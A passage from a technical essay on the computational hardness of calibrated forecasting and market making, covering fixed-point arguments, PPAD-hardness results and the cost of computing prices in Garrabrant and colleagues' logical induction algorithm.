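This is a list with one number per outcome. A forecaster is weakly calibrated if the error tends to zero for every such test, whatever outcomes occur. For a single event, weak calibration is essentially the smooth calibration described in the third section, in which errors at nearby forecasts can cancel.

### A forecaster that solves a fixed-point problem every day

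Kakade and Foster's forecaster divides the space of forecasts into small cells, as Scarf's algorithm does. Any forecast p is a weighted average of the corners of its cell, with weight w_v(p) on corner v. Each corner keeps a record μ(v) of past errors, and the forecaster shares out every new error among the nearby corners according to these weights. For its next forecast, it looks for a fixed point of

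ρ(p) = p + Σ_v w_v(p) μ(v)

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point once we enlarge the space slightly. At a fixed point the weighted records cancel, so the next error can't reinforce the old ones, whatever the outcome. With a single event, finding the fixed point amounts to interpolating between two neighbouring records with opposite signs.

Kakade and Foster prove that the squares of the records add up to at most 9/T after T days. The error on any gradual test is then at most 3√(|V|/T), where |V| is the number of corners, plus a term that shrinks with the size of the cells. This bound covers infinitely many tests at once, but |V| grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Ten outcomes with probabilities in whole percentages give about four trillion corners, so the bound is useless until the forecaster has made forecasts for more than four trillion days.

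### Why the errors don't cancel

*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives a short argument that no weakly calibrated forecaster can avoid fixed points. Suppose the outcomes depend on the forecast, so that on a day with forecast p they occur with frequencies g(p), where g is continuous. On days with forecasts close to p, the average outcome is close to g(p), and weak calibration requires it to be close to p. Any forecast the forecaster makes often must therefore be an approximate fixed point of g.

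Take two cities, A and B, and the rotation (a, b) → (1 − b, a) from the second section, whose only fixed point is (0.5, 0.5). A forecaster could try going round the fixed point:

| Forecast for A and B | Actual frequency of rain in A and B |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.5 |

Over the whole cycle, the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 50% in each city. But a test that gives weight only to forecasts near (0.6, 0.5) picks out the days in the first row, when it rains less often than forecast in A and more often in B.

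Kakade and Foster applied the idea to games. A public forecaster announces a probability for every combination of the players' actions. Each player rounds the forecast at random to a nearby corner, ignores what it implies about their own action, and plays a best response to the rest. A best response can jump when the forecast changes slightly, but the rounding probabilities change gradually, so the players' overall behaviour is a continuous function of the forecast. At a fixed point of this function, the players choose independently and each responds almost optimally to a correct forecast of the others, so their behaviour is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

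The forecasts are therefore close to approximate Nash equilibria on all but a vanishing fraction of days. Because the players may move from one equilibrium to another, the record of play converges to a mixture of such equilibria. Ordinary calibration guarantees only correlated equilibria. The forecaster doesn't need to know anyone's payoffs. However, the method isn't a fast way to compute equilibria, because it takes time exponential in the number of players and actions to converge.

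### The Hazan–Kakade theorem

In *Does an Efficient Calibrated Forecasting Strategy Exist?*, Abernethy and Mannor (2011) pointed out that efficient calibrated forecasting was known only for yes-or-no outcomes, and asked whether it was possible for more than two outcomes. Finding Nash equilibria was already known to be PPAD-complete. In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade (2012) used the connection between calibration and games to show that a fast weakly calibrated forecaster could be used to find approximate equilibria quickly.

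They start with a game between two players who have d actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. The forecaster predicts the pair of actions, so there are d² outcomes. The algorithm works like this:

1. The forecaster announces a probability for each pair of actions.
2. For each player, the algorithm computes a smoothed best response to what the forecast implies about the opponent. This is the average of the best responses to all forecasts that differ by at most δ in each probability.
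3. It draws an action for each player from these responses and tells the forecaster the resulting pair.
4. After T days, it picks one of the days at random, rounds that day's forecast at random to a corner p of its cell, and outputs the smoothed best responses to p.

Let C be the calibration rate, which is the total size of the errors at all the corners, and let ε be a bound on the diameter of the cells. The drawn actions match the smoothed responses on average, so a low C means that the forecasts are close to the responses they cause. Hazan and Kakade show that the expected distance between p and the response to p is at most

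C + ε + 4ε/δ²

The last term allows for the difference between the response to p and the response to the original forecast. Smoothing over a wider range makes this term smaller, but it also makes the responses worse, costing a player up to 2dδ in payoff. They set δ = ε^(1/3) as a compromise. With probability above 1/2, the algorithm then returns strategies from which neither player can gain more than

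4C + 22dε^(1/3)

by switching. For ten actions each and a maximum gain of 0.1, a calibration rate of 0.0125 and an ε of about 10^−11 would do. Such an ε is extremely small, but it shrinks only polynomially. Doubling the number of actions, or halving the gain we tolerate, divides it by eight.

The theorem concerns forecasters that reach a calibration rate of ε^c for every ε, where c is any fixed positive number. If such a forecaster ran in total time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of outcomes, a randomised algorithm could solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time, which few researchers think is possible.

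The theorem doesn't rule out every useful forecaster. The time limit applies to the total over all days, so each day's forecast might still be quick to compute if calibration took exponentially many days. When the number of outcomes is fixed and small, the number of cells is polynomial in 1/ε, which removes the obstacle. The proof also needs cells smaller than 1/d³, so it doesn't cover forecasters that only have to meet a fixed, rough accuracy.

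### Random forecasts

Hazan and Kakade left open whether ordinary calibration, which requires random forecasts, is also hard to compute, and how many days calibration takes when computation is unlimited. Peng (2025) partly answered both questions in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*. For one event with d outcomes, Peng's forecaster reduces its average error to ε after roughly d^(1/ε²) days. Each day, it randomly picks one of about log(d)/ε² simple rules and announces that rule's forecast, which is the frequency of each outcome over a recent period whose length depends on the rule. The forecaster doesn't have to find a fixed point, and each day's computation takes about d log(1/ε) steps.

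Peng also proved that every forecaster needs at least about d^(log(1/ε)) days to reach error ε. Reaching an error as small as 1/d therefore takes more than polynomially many days, even with unlimited computing power.

For d separate yes-or-no events, such as rain in d cities, Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the number of days from (1/ε)^O(d) to d^O(1/ε). Their forecaster computes a weighted average of past outcomes each day, with weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on going back in time, and stores it. It then draws its forecast from the stored averages using the same weights. The constants in the exponents are unknown, but if we set them to 1, the bounds for 20 cities are:

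| Average error | Days with a grid of forecasts | Days with harmonic weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10^20 | 10^13 |
| 0.01 | 10^40 | 10^130 |

The new method is better than the earlier one for rough accuracy but far worse for fine accuracy, and both would take longer than the lifetime of a weather service to finish.

### Regret against a family of deviations

Long-run guarantees other than calibration can also require fixed points. In *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms, and Convergence to Equilibria*, Hazan and Kale (2007) studied a learner who chooses a point x_t, such as a list of prices, from a convex set each day t and then finds out the payoff of every point in the set. A deviation is a continuous map φ from the set to itself, representing the policy of choosing φ(x) whenever the learner chose x. The learner's regret against a family of deviations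 is the total payoff of the best deviation in the family minus the learner's own total payoff.

They proved that a fast learner can keep its regret growing no faster than T raised to some fixed power less than 1 exactly when a fast algorithm can approximate fixed points of the deviations and their weighted averages.

We can use such a learner to find an approximate fixed point of φ by choosing the payoffs. Each day, we set the payoff to zero at the learner's point x_t and make it rise by one for each unit of distance in the direction of φ(x_t). Deviating to φ(x_t) would then have earned the learner the distance between the two points. If that distance is more than ε every day, the regret after T days is more than εT. Since the learner's regret never exceeds √T, the distance can't stay above ε for longer than 1/ε² days. For ε = 0.01, φ must move at least one of the first 10,000 points by at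 most 0.01, which makes that point an approximate fixed point.

In the other direction, suppose we can find fixed points. The learner gives each of N deviations a weight, and increases the weights of those that would have done well. Every day, it chooses an approximate fixed point of the weighted average of the deviations. Applying the average deviation to this choice would barely change it, so the only regret left, of order √(T log N), comes from not knowing the best weights in advance.

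Averaging the deviations is the same trick as merging a list of traders into one. A deviation φ corresponds to a trader who orders φ(p) − p at prices p, and a fixed point of the averaged deviation is a price list at which the merged trader orders nothing. Squaring the number of deviations increases the bound on regret by a factor of only √2, although the learner has to evaluate them all. Finding a fixed point of the averaged map can be intractable when the map has many dimensions.

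### Ordinary regret

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best fixed choice, so its deviations are constant maps, such as "choose q every day". An average of constant maps is also constant, and its value is its fixed point, so the learner doesn't need to search for one.

The standard method is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. As *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets it out, each of K options starts with a weight of 1, and the learner picks an option with probability proportional to its weight. Once the day's losses are known, it multiplies every option's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number. With losses between 0 and 1 and η = √(8 ln K / T), the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the best option by at most

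√((T/2) ln K)

a bound that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. No algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor, according to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019).

Suppose a forecaster follows one of 100 weather models each day for 10,000 days. Then η is about 0.06, so a model loses about 6% of its weight on a day when it does as badly as possible. The forecaster's total loss is at most 152 more than the best model's, or about 0.015 more per day. With a million models, the limit rises only to 263. The computation grows in proportion to the number of models, since each has a weight to update.

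Linear deviations lie between constant and arbitrary ones, and a learner can find their fixed points by solving linear equations. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic deviations if the learner must commit to a single point each day.

### Which guarantees are hard for a market maker

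The problem remains hard for a market maker who faces only one trader and limits that trader's average profit rather than daily profit. Hazan and Kakade's proof does not settle this case, because it uses an enormous number of tests, one for every corner of the grid. Hazan and Kale's argument does extend to it, although neither paper states the result in this form.

Let f be any continuous function from the cube of price lists to itself, and let the trader order f(p) − p. As the second section showed, this trader's profit in its best world is at least |f(p) − p|². Suppose that every day, after the market maker has posted its prices, the outcomes turn out to be the best ones for the trader. Its total profit over T days is then at least

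Σ_t |f(p_t) − p_t|²

If the market maker keeps this total below √T, then on at least one day f moves the posted prices by less than T^(−1/4). This bound is 0.1 after 10,000 days and 0.01 after 100 million. A fast market maker with this guarantee would therefore give us a fast way to find approximate fixed points. Judging the market maker on its long-run average makes the problem easier by at most a polynomial factor.

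Finding the prices takes less computation when the traders' order for each city depends only on that city's price, because the market maker can then run one bisection per city. At ten probes per city, 20 cities take 200 probes. Separate bisections are enough to pass gradual tests of each city's forecasts, but not tests of combinations, such as the days when the forecast is near 30% for one city and near 80% for another.

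For a forecaster or learner that must commit to a single point each day, the costs are:

| Long-run guarantee | What it must find each day | Difficulty with many dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low ordinary regret | A weighted average | Easy |
| Weak calibration for each event separately | One zero per event | Easy |
| Low regret against linear deviations | A solution to linear equations | Polynomial time |
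| Low regret against quadratic deviations | A fixed point | PPAD-hard |
| Weak calibration for all events jointly | A fixed point | PPAD-hard |

The argument about the single trader fails if the market maker draws its prices at random and the outcomes can't depend on the draw. The trader's gains at some prices can then offset its losses at others, as the errors did in the cycle of forecasts for two cities. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses such random forecasts to pass infinite families of joint tests, with errors of order √T and only polynomial computation per day.

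## Logical induction in 2016: pricing every sentence against every efficient trader

A weather forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but mathematical proofs don't arrive on a schedule. A share in "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" pays out when somebody works out the digit. Some shares never pay out, because their sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof. The market maker that Garrabrant and colleagues designed has to price sentences like these every day, against every trader whose strategy a computer can produce in polynomial time. It merges the traders into one, as in the first section, but it must also limit each trader's losses, which depend on what mathematicians have proved so far.

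### The criterion

A *deductive process* is a program that supplies the market with proved sentences. On day n, it lists every sentence proved so far. For example, that list could contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

A world is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still get a digit of π wrong, because nobody has yet finished the computation that would rule it out.

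On any day, a trader's net worth in a plausible world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A trader can profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" is on the list of proved sentences, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat this without limit.

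Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion by describing a trader who would exploit any market that lacked them. Prices must converge, for instance, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n must approach $1, however long the proofs are. If that price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least a cent. When the digits of π are too hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

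*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) calls the criterion a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can reliably beat a market because its prices already reflect what people know. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests that a program dealing with an unfamiliar program could use the criterion to price the sentence "it will cooperate with me" while still looking for a proof.

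### Listing the traders

The algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, because no general method can tell whether a given program runs in polynomial time. Each pair defines a trader. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for up to p(n) steps, where p is the polynomial. If the program produces a valid strategy within that limit, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. The list therefore includes every polynomial-time trader and no others.

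A strategy is a formula that computes an order for each sentence from past prices and today's. It may use fractions, addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers, and division by numbers that are at least 1. Formulas built this way are continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem there are prices that the merged trader cannot exploit.

The time limit applies only to writing the formula. Evaluating it may take much longer.

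### Keeping each trader within a budget

A subroutine called Budgeter prevents a trader from losing more than b dollars in any plausible world. Let V be the trader's net worth so far in some plausible world, counting from zero, and let L be what today's order would lose there. Budgeter multiplies the order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, L / (b + V))

For example, suppose a trader has a budget of $1 and has bought one share of A for 40 cents. Today it wants two shares of B at 50 cents each. If A and B are both false, the order loses $1 when the trader has only 60 cents left, so Budgeter cuts the order to 1.2 shares. But if "A or B" is already on the list of proved sentences, a world where both are false is no longer plausible. The worst remaining world for the order is one where A is true and B is false. The trader has $1.60 in that world, enough to cover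 the $1 loss, so it can buy both shares of B.

Budgeter has to ignore implausible worlds, or it would stop successful traders. The trader in the first section who buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day has spent $10 after 20 days. If a proof arrives on day 15, the shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world from then on, and a budget of $10 is enough for the trader to continue forever.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, restate the algorithm with a simpler rule that cancels any order that could break the budget. They say that this makes no difference, but cancelling can introduce a jump in demand. Suppose a trader with $1 wants two shares at any price, while another sells 1.25 shares at any price. Under the simpler rule, the first trader buys two shares at prices up to 50 cents and none above that. Total demand jumps from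 +0.75 to −1.25 without passing through zero, and at every price the merged trader gains at least 37 cents in some world. Budgeter instead lets the first trader buy as many of the two shares as its dollar can pay for. At 80 cents that is 1.25 shares, so the orders cancel.

### Merging the traders and setting the prices

The market maker can't know in advance how much a trader might lose before it starts to win. A subroutine called TradingFirm therefore runs every trader with every budget and adds up the orders:

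Σ_k Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (trader k with a budget of b dollars)

As in the first section, trader k starts on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but if a trader could have lost at most $40 by today, all its copies with budgets above $40 place the same order, so their terms can be combined into one.

MarketMaker, the subroutine that sets the prices, then runs the brute-force search from the first section, limiting the merged trader's gain in any world to 2^−n dollars on day n. Because the limit applies to the total gain, the trader may buy a tiny amount at a middling price. On day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and 0.002 shares bought at 60 cents can gain at most 0.08 cents. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) leaves out such trades when it describes the search as finding prices at which the trader buys only above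 1 − 2^−n and sells only below 2^−n.

### Why this works

Suppose trader k on the list exploits the resulting market. Its losses in plausible worlds are bounded, so for some b it never loses as much as b dollars. Budgeter therefore doesn't change the copy with budget b, and that copy also exploits the market.

All the other copies together can lose at most the sum of 2^(−k−b) × b over all k and b, which is $2. If the exploiting copy has made X dollars in some plausible world, TradingFirm has therefore made at least

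2^(−k−b) X − 2

dollars there. But MarketMaker's daily limits keep TradingFirm's total gain below $1. It follows that X is less than 3 × 2^(k+b), so the trader's gains have an upper limit and it doesn't exploit the market after all.

### What one day costs

To set one day's prices, the market maker simulates the traders, works out which worlds are plausible, and searches for prices.

The time needed to simulate the traders depends on how they are listed. If trader k may run for n^k steps on day n, the ten traders active on day 10 may take about 11 billion steps between them. Admitting traders more slowly reduces the work without affecting the proof, since each trader still misses only a finite number of days. If trader k joins on day 2^(2^k), only four traders are active on day one million, and the slowest of them may take n^4 steps. But the list includes traders with a limit of n^k steps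 for every k, so the total eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

Finding a trader's worst plausible world can be hard in itself. Suppose every proved sentence has the form "A or B", and a trader holds one share of each basic sentence. Its holdings are then worth least in the plausible world with the fewest true basic sentences. Finding that world is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that only the sentences a trader holds need checking, which makes the task finite but not necessarily fast.

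According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the algorithm used arbitrage rules to build in logic instead. A trader with a share of a sentence and a share of its negation could exchange both with the market maker for $1. If the shares cost 50 cents and 45 cents, the trader gains 5 cents, and trades like this push the two prices towards a total of $1. Similar rules covered "and" and "or". The traders had to find the profitable combinations themselves.

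Checking a candidate list of prices is easier. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a check that goes through the worlds one by one, which for 20 sentences means about a million worlds. But MarketMaker counts every assignment of true and false as a world, so the sentence-by-sentence sum from the first section is enough:

| Order | Price | Best-case gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 0.02 shares | $0.70 | $0.0060 |
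| Sell 0.01 shares | $0.40 | $0.0040 |
| Buy 0.005 shares | $0.90 | $0.0005 |
| Total | | $0.0105 |

MarketMaker would accept these prices on day 6, when the limit is $0.0156, but not on day 7, when it is $0.0078. If it counted only plausible worlds, it could no longer treat the sentences separately, and this check would be NP-hard as well.

That leaves the search. Suppose the ten traders on day 10 bet on 20 sentences, and prices to the nearest tenth of a cent are accurate enough:

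| Part of the work | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Steps to run the traders | 1.1 × 10^10 |
| Worlds to test for plausibility | 10^6 |
| Gains to add up per candidate | 20 |
| Candidate lists of prices | 10^60 |

Twice as many sentences would square the number of worlds as well as the number of candidates.

### How precise the prices must be

The limit on the gain of the merged trader, TradingFirm, halves every day, so by day 100 it is below 10^−30 dollars. The proof only requires the limits to have a finite sum, so they could shrink more slowly. A limit of 1/(n(n + 1)) dollars on day n also adds up to $1, and on day 100 it is still about a hundredth of a cent. A constant limit of one cent would not work for this proof, because TradingFirm could then make a cent every day forever.

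Even with a generous limit, a single trader can use the repeated squaring from the second section to force the market maker to use a very long fraction as a price. A formula may define a quantity once and reuse it, so the trader can square 2 thirty times to get K = 2^(2^30). At price p, it orders K(1/2 − p²) shares, up to one share in either direction. If p is a fraction with denominator q, then 1/2 − p² can't be zero, because √2 is irrational, and its size is at least 1/(2q²). To keep this trader's gain small, q² must be larger than K. The price's denominator then has more than 500 million binary digits, while the trader's formula takes about 30 short lines. The brute-force search would have to go through all the simpler fractions first.

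The market maker can calculate a limit on the search in advance. It uses the trader's formula to work out how steeply the order can change with prices, and therefore how fine a grid must be to guarantee that it contains acceptable prices. If the deductive process and the list of traders can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start, then so can the whole algorithm, which makes it *primitive recursive*. Its running time grows faster than an exponential but more slowly than the Ackermann function, the standard example of a computable function that grows too fast for such loops.

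The exact running time depends on how the algorithm orders its lists of traders and fractions, but Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime".

### Nobody can compute how long learning takes

Choosing an order for the lists would determine the running time, but no order would let us compute when the prices become accurate. The price of every provable sentence approaches $1. However, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any logical inductor whose axioms can describe computer programs, no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above, say, 99 cents.

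The proof uses the fact that an unprovable sentence can't have a price that approaches $1. If it did, a trader could sell one share above 1/2, another above 3/4, another above 7/8, and so on, risking at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1 in all. Because the sentence is never proved, there is always a plausible world in which it is false. In that world, the trader keeps the price of every share it has sold, so its profit grows without limit as it sells more.

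No computable function can give the day for each sentence and each level of accuracy. If one existed, we could find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof. The other would look for a price too low for a provable sentence, such as 98 cents after the day from which a provable sentence should stay above 99. If the sentence is provable, the first search would find a proof. If it isn't, its price stays some distance below $1, so the second search would eventually find a price that is too low at some level of accuracy. The two searches would therefore decide provability, which no algorithm can do for axioms of this kind.

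This limit applies no matter how much computing time the market maker uses each day. It also applies to patterns, because a sequence that repeats the same theorem every day counts as a pattern.

### Sentences about today's price

Some sentences refer to the market itself, like the one in the first section that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues study a sequence of these, with one sentence per day and any threshold between 0 and 1. They prove that the nth sentence's price on day n approaches the threshold as n grows.

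Suppose each day's sentence is true exactly when its own price that day is below 80 cents. If the price kept falling below 79 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make at least 21 cents. If it kept rising above 81 cents, a trader could also profit by selling. The price must therefore approach 80 cents so closely that a trader who sees it only to finite precision can't tell which side it is on. If the sentences are true with a steady frequency in the long run, that frequency must be 80%, since otherwise traders could profit from a predictable bias.

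Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to being questioned by a friend who has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that your probability for this very claim will be below 80% at 10am tomorrow. If you become sure of either answer, you should expect to be wrong. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't predict what the scanner will show.

Two sentences can also refer to each other's prices. Suppose that each day has a new pair of sentences, where A says that today's price of B is below 1/2 and B says that today's price of A is above 1/2. If the prices of A and B are a and b, the two-event trader from the first section orders 1/2 − b shares of A and a − 1/2 shares of B. It buys A when b is below 1/2, which makes A true, and sells A when b is above 1/2, which makes A false. It likewise buys B when B is true and sells B when B is false, so it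 always gets its best-case profit, which is half of |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2|. A logical inductor must therefore bring both prices towards the fixed point at 1/2.

### Why the prices take more than polynomial time

Sentences about today's price also give a lower bound on computing time. The following argument is not in Garrabrant and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their definitions and a deductive process that eventually settles every claim about what a program outputs.

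If a program could compute the market's prices up to day n in time polynomial in n, a polynomial-time trader could run the same program. On day n, the trader would compute that day's price for the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2". The price determines whether the sentence is true, so the trader would buy a share if the price is below 1/2 and sell one otherwise. Each bet would make at least 50 cents and risk at most 50 cents.

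This trader behaves like the jumping trader from the first section, but it doesn't break the continuity rule. It submits the formula "buy one share" or "sell one share", and a constant order is continuous. The jump occurs in the trader's calculation before it writes the formula.

But the trader can't simply bet every day. Until the deductive process settles a sentence, a bet on it may lose in some plausible worlds. Suppose the sentence from day n is settled on day n³. By day 1,000, a trader that bets daily has gained at least $5 from ten settled bets, but its 990 open bets could lose up to $495 in total. Its possible losses grow without limit, so it doesn't exploit the market by the definition above.

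The trader must therefore wait for each bet to settle before making the next. It bets on day 2, then on days 8, 512 and 134,217,728. By the fourth bet, it has settled only three and made at least $1.50, but its gains grow without limit and it never has more than 50 cents at risk. If the deductive process is slow, the trader can run it in the background for n steps on day n and learn the results late. Garrabrant and colleagues use similar waiting traders in their proofs, and note that more sophisticated traders could make money faster.

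So no program can compute the prices of a logical inductor of this kind in polynomial time. The trader could stop the pricing program after n² steps, or after any other fixed power of n, and bet only when the program had finished. If it finished in time on infinitely many days, the trader could bet on infinitely many of them. For any fixed power of n, the total computing time up to day n must therefore exceed that power on all but finitely many days.

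*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) studies a similar contest without time limits. A market can simulate any trading program that always returns an answer, then move every price against it. Suppose the trader holds one share, then bets against one share, then does nothing. If the price starts at 100 and moves by 10% each time, the market can move it to 90, 99 and 108.9, and the trader loses 19. But a trader who has the program that generates the prices can compute each move in advance and profit from all of them. Svozil notes that the two sides can't both respond last, even with access to code. In logical induction, the market maker responds last because it takes more time than any trader on the list.

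### From one hard day to the whole market

The lower bound is weak. A running time of n^(log log n) satisfies it, and for n equal to one million that is less than n³ if we use natural logarithms. MarketMaker's brute-force search takes vastly longer. The second section showed that finding prices against a single continuous trader is already PPAD-hard, but this doesn't close the gap, because MarketMaker does more than the criterion requires. It limits the merged trader's gain every day and in every world, including worlds that a proof will soon rule out. A logical inductor may price badly on any finite number of days and lose any finite amount to each trader.

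Self-referential sentences can also force the market maker to solve a hard fixed-point problem, because their truth, like an adversary's choices, can depend on the prices. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes a new continuous function f every day, using the formulas that traders may use, and f maps lists of d prices to lists of d prices. For each i from 1 to d, let the ith sentence be "f(p)_i > p_i", where p is the list of that day's prices for these same d sentences. A trader who orders (f(p)_i − p_i)/d shares of each sentence always gets its best-case profit, which is at least the square of the average distance between f(p)_i and p_i. The trader never risks more than $1 on a day's order. If that average distance exceeded some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader who waits for its bets to settle could exploit the market. The market's prices must therefore become approximate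 fixed points of the functions in the sequence.

This extension of the two-sentence example, also not in the 2016 paper, shows that a logical inductor eventually solves one fixed-point problem after another. It still doesn't turn PPAD-hardness into a bound on the running time, because PPAD-hardness concerns the hardest functions of a given size. Up to 2^s functions take s bits to write down, so a sequence with one function a day needs about 2^s days to include them all. By then, 2^s steps is only linear in the day number. A sequence whose functions grow in size faster has to leave most of them out, possibly including the hard ones.

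A stronger lower bound would need a program that quickly writes one large function a day, each with fixed points that are hard to find even for someone who has the program. Such a program may well exist, but the worst-case theorems don't provide one.

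## Whether a rough price is cheaper to find, 2015 to 2026

The market maker in logical induction halves its tolerance every day because it must keep its total losses to at most $1. Other market makers could accept larger losses, and would use rough prices if those took much less time to find. But even very rough prices are PPAD-hard to find when one trader bets on many events. Two-player games are easier, and a rough solution to one takes much less computation than an exact solution.

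### What accuracy is for

A market maker can keep its total loss below a fixed amount only if its daily tolerances have a finite sum. If it only needs to keep the average loss small, it can use the same small tolerance every day, but its total loss may then grow without limit.

| Guarantee | Tolerance on day n | On day 1,000,000 | Most it can lose by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total loss of at most $1, forever | 1/(n(n + 1)) | a ten-billionth of a cent | $1 |
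| Total loss of at most √T after T days | 1/(2√n) | 0.05 cents | $1,000 |
| Average loss of at most one cent | 0.01 | 1 cent | $10,000 |

Logical induction needs the first guarantee. The second resembles the guarantees for smooth calibration and regret.

Rough prices leave brute force with fewer lists of prices to test, but still too many. In steps of ten cents, each event has 11 possible prices instead of 101, so 20 events have about 7 × 10^20 lists instead of 10^40. Testing the smaller number at a billion lists per second would still take about 20,000 years. The number of lists still grows exponentially with the number of events, as does the 1989 query bound when the accuracy is a fixed small constant.

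### Games with two choices per player

In 2015, Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some constant error in games with many players and two strategies per player. Earlier hardness proofs applied only when the allowed error shrank as the game grew.

These games translate into bets. Each player i has one event, whose price p_i is the probability that the player chooses the first strategy. The trader's order s_i is the amount by which the first strategy would pay player i more than the second, given what the others do. A player who switches to always choosing the first strategy gains s_i(1 − p_i), and one who switches to always choosing the second gains −s_i × p_i. These are the trader's profits on event i if it turns out true or false, respectively. So prices at which the trader gains at most ε on each event are the same as strategies from which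 no player can gain more than ε by switching.

The two-event trader from the first section, who orders 1/2 − b shares of A and a − 1/2 shares of B, corresponds to the game of matching pennies. One player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

### Pure-Circuit

Rubinstein's theorem left open how large the constant could be. Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and Themistoklis Melissourgos got much larger constants from a problem called Pure-Circuit. A circuit has nodes, and each node is the output of exactly one gate. The task is to give every node the value 0, 1 or ⊥ (neither) so that all the gates are satisfied:

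| Gate | Input | Required output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NOT | 0 or 1 | The opposite value |
| NAND | Both inputs 1 | 0 |
| NAND | At least one input 0 | 1 |
| PURIFY | 0 or 1 | Both outputs equal the input |
| PURIFY | ⊥ | At least one output is 0 or 1 |

In all other cases the output can be anything.

Circuits may contain loops, which is why ⊥ is necessary. If three NOT gates form a ring, a 0 or 1 at any node leads to a contradiction after one trip around the ring, so all three nodes must be ⊥. Setting every node to ⊥ would solve any circuit without PURIFY gates, but including these gates makes the problem PPAD-complete.

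We can turn any such circuit into a trader. This version isn't in their papers, but it shows how rough a price can be and still be hard to find. Make one event per node, and read a price of at most 49 cents as 0, a price of at least 51 cents as 1, and anything in between as ⊥. For each event, the trader works out a target price f from the prices of the gate's inputs and orders f − p shares:

- For a NAND gate, f is 1 if the lower input price is at most 0.49 and 0 if it is at least 0.51, with a straight line in between. A NOT gate works the same way with one input.
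- For a PURIFY gate, the first output's target rises from 0 to 1 as the input price goes from 0.50 to 0.51. The second output's target does so as the input price goes from 0.49 to 0.50.

At least one PURIFY target is exactly 0 or 1, whatever the input price. For example, the targets are 0 and 0.7 when the input price is 0.497.

If a gate requires an output of 1, the target is 1, and the trader buys 1 − p shares and gains (1 − p)² if the event happens. If that gain is at most 24 cents, p is above 0.51, and we read the node as 1. The same argument works for an output of 0. Prices at which the trader gains at most 24 cents on every event therefore solve the circuit, so finding them is PPAD-hard.

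If the trader is allowed to gain up to 25 cents per event, the market maker can price everything at 50 cents without computing anything. At that price, the trader never orders more than half a share of anything, and so never gains more than 25 cents on an event. Steeper lines would bring the tolerance at which the problem is hard as close to 25 cents as we like.

### Buyers that act as gates

Buyers with ordinary tastes can imitate the same gates in the markets that economists study. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026), first presented in 2024, uses Fisher markets, where buyers start with money and there is one unit of each good. Each node of the circuit becomes a good, whose price stands for 1 if it is at least a threshold H and for 0 if it is close to zero.

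A NOT gate turns a high input price into a low output price, and vice versa, using a buyer called the inverter. The inverter first buys 4/11 of a unit of the input good, then spends whatever is left on the output good. It has just enough money to buy the input good at price H, so if the input good costs xH, it has (4/11)(1 − x)H left. Other buyers take 10/11 of the output good, so this money pays for the remaining 1/11 of a unit. The output price is therefore 4(1 − x)H, capped at H because above that price the inverter would rather buy a third good.

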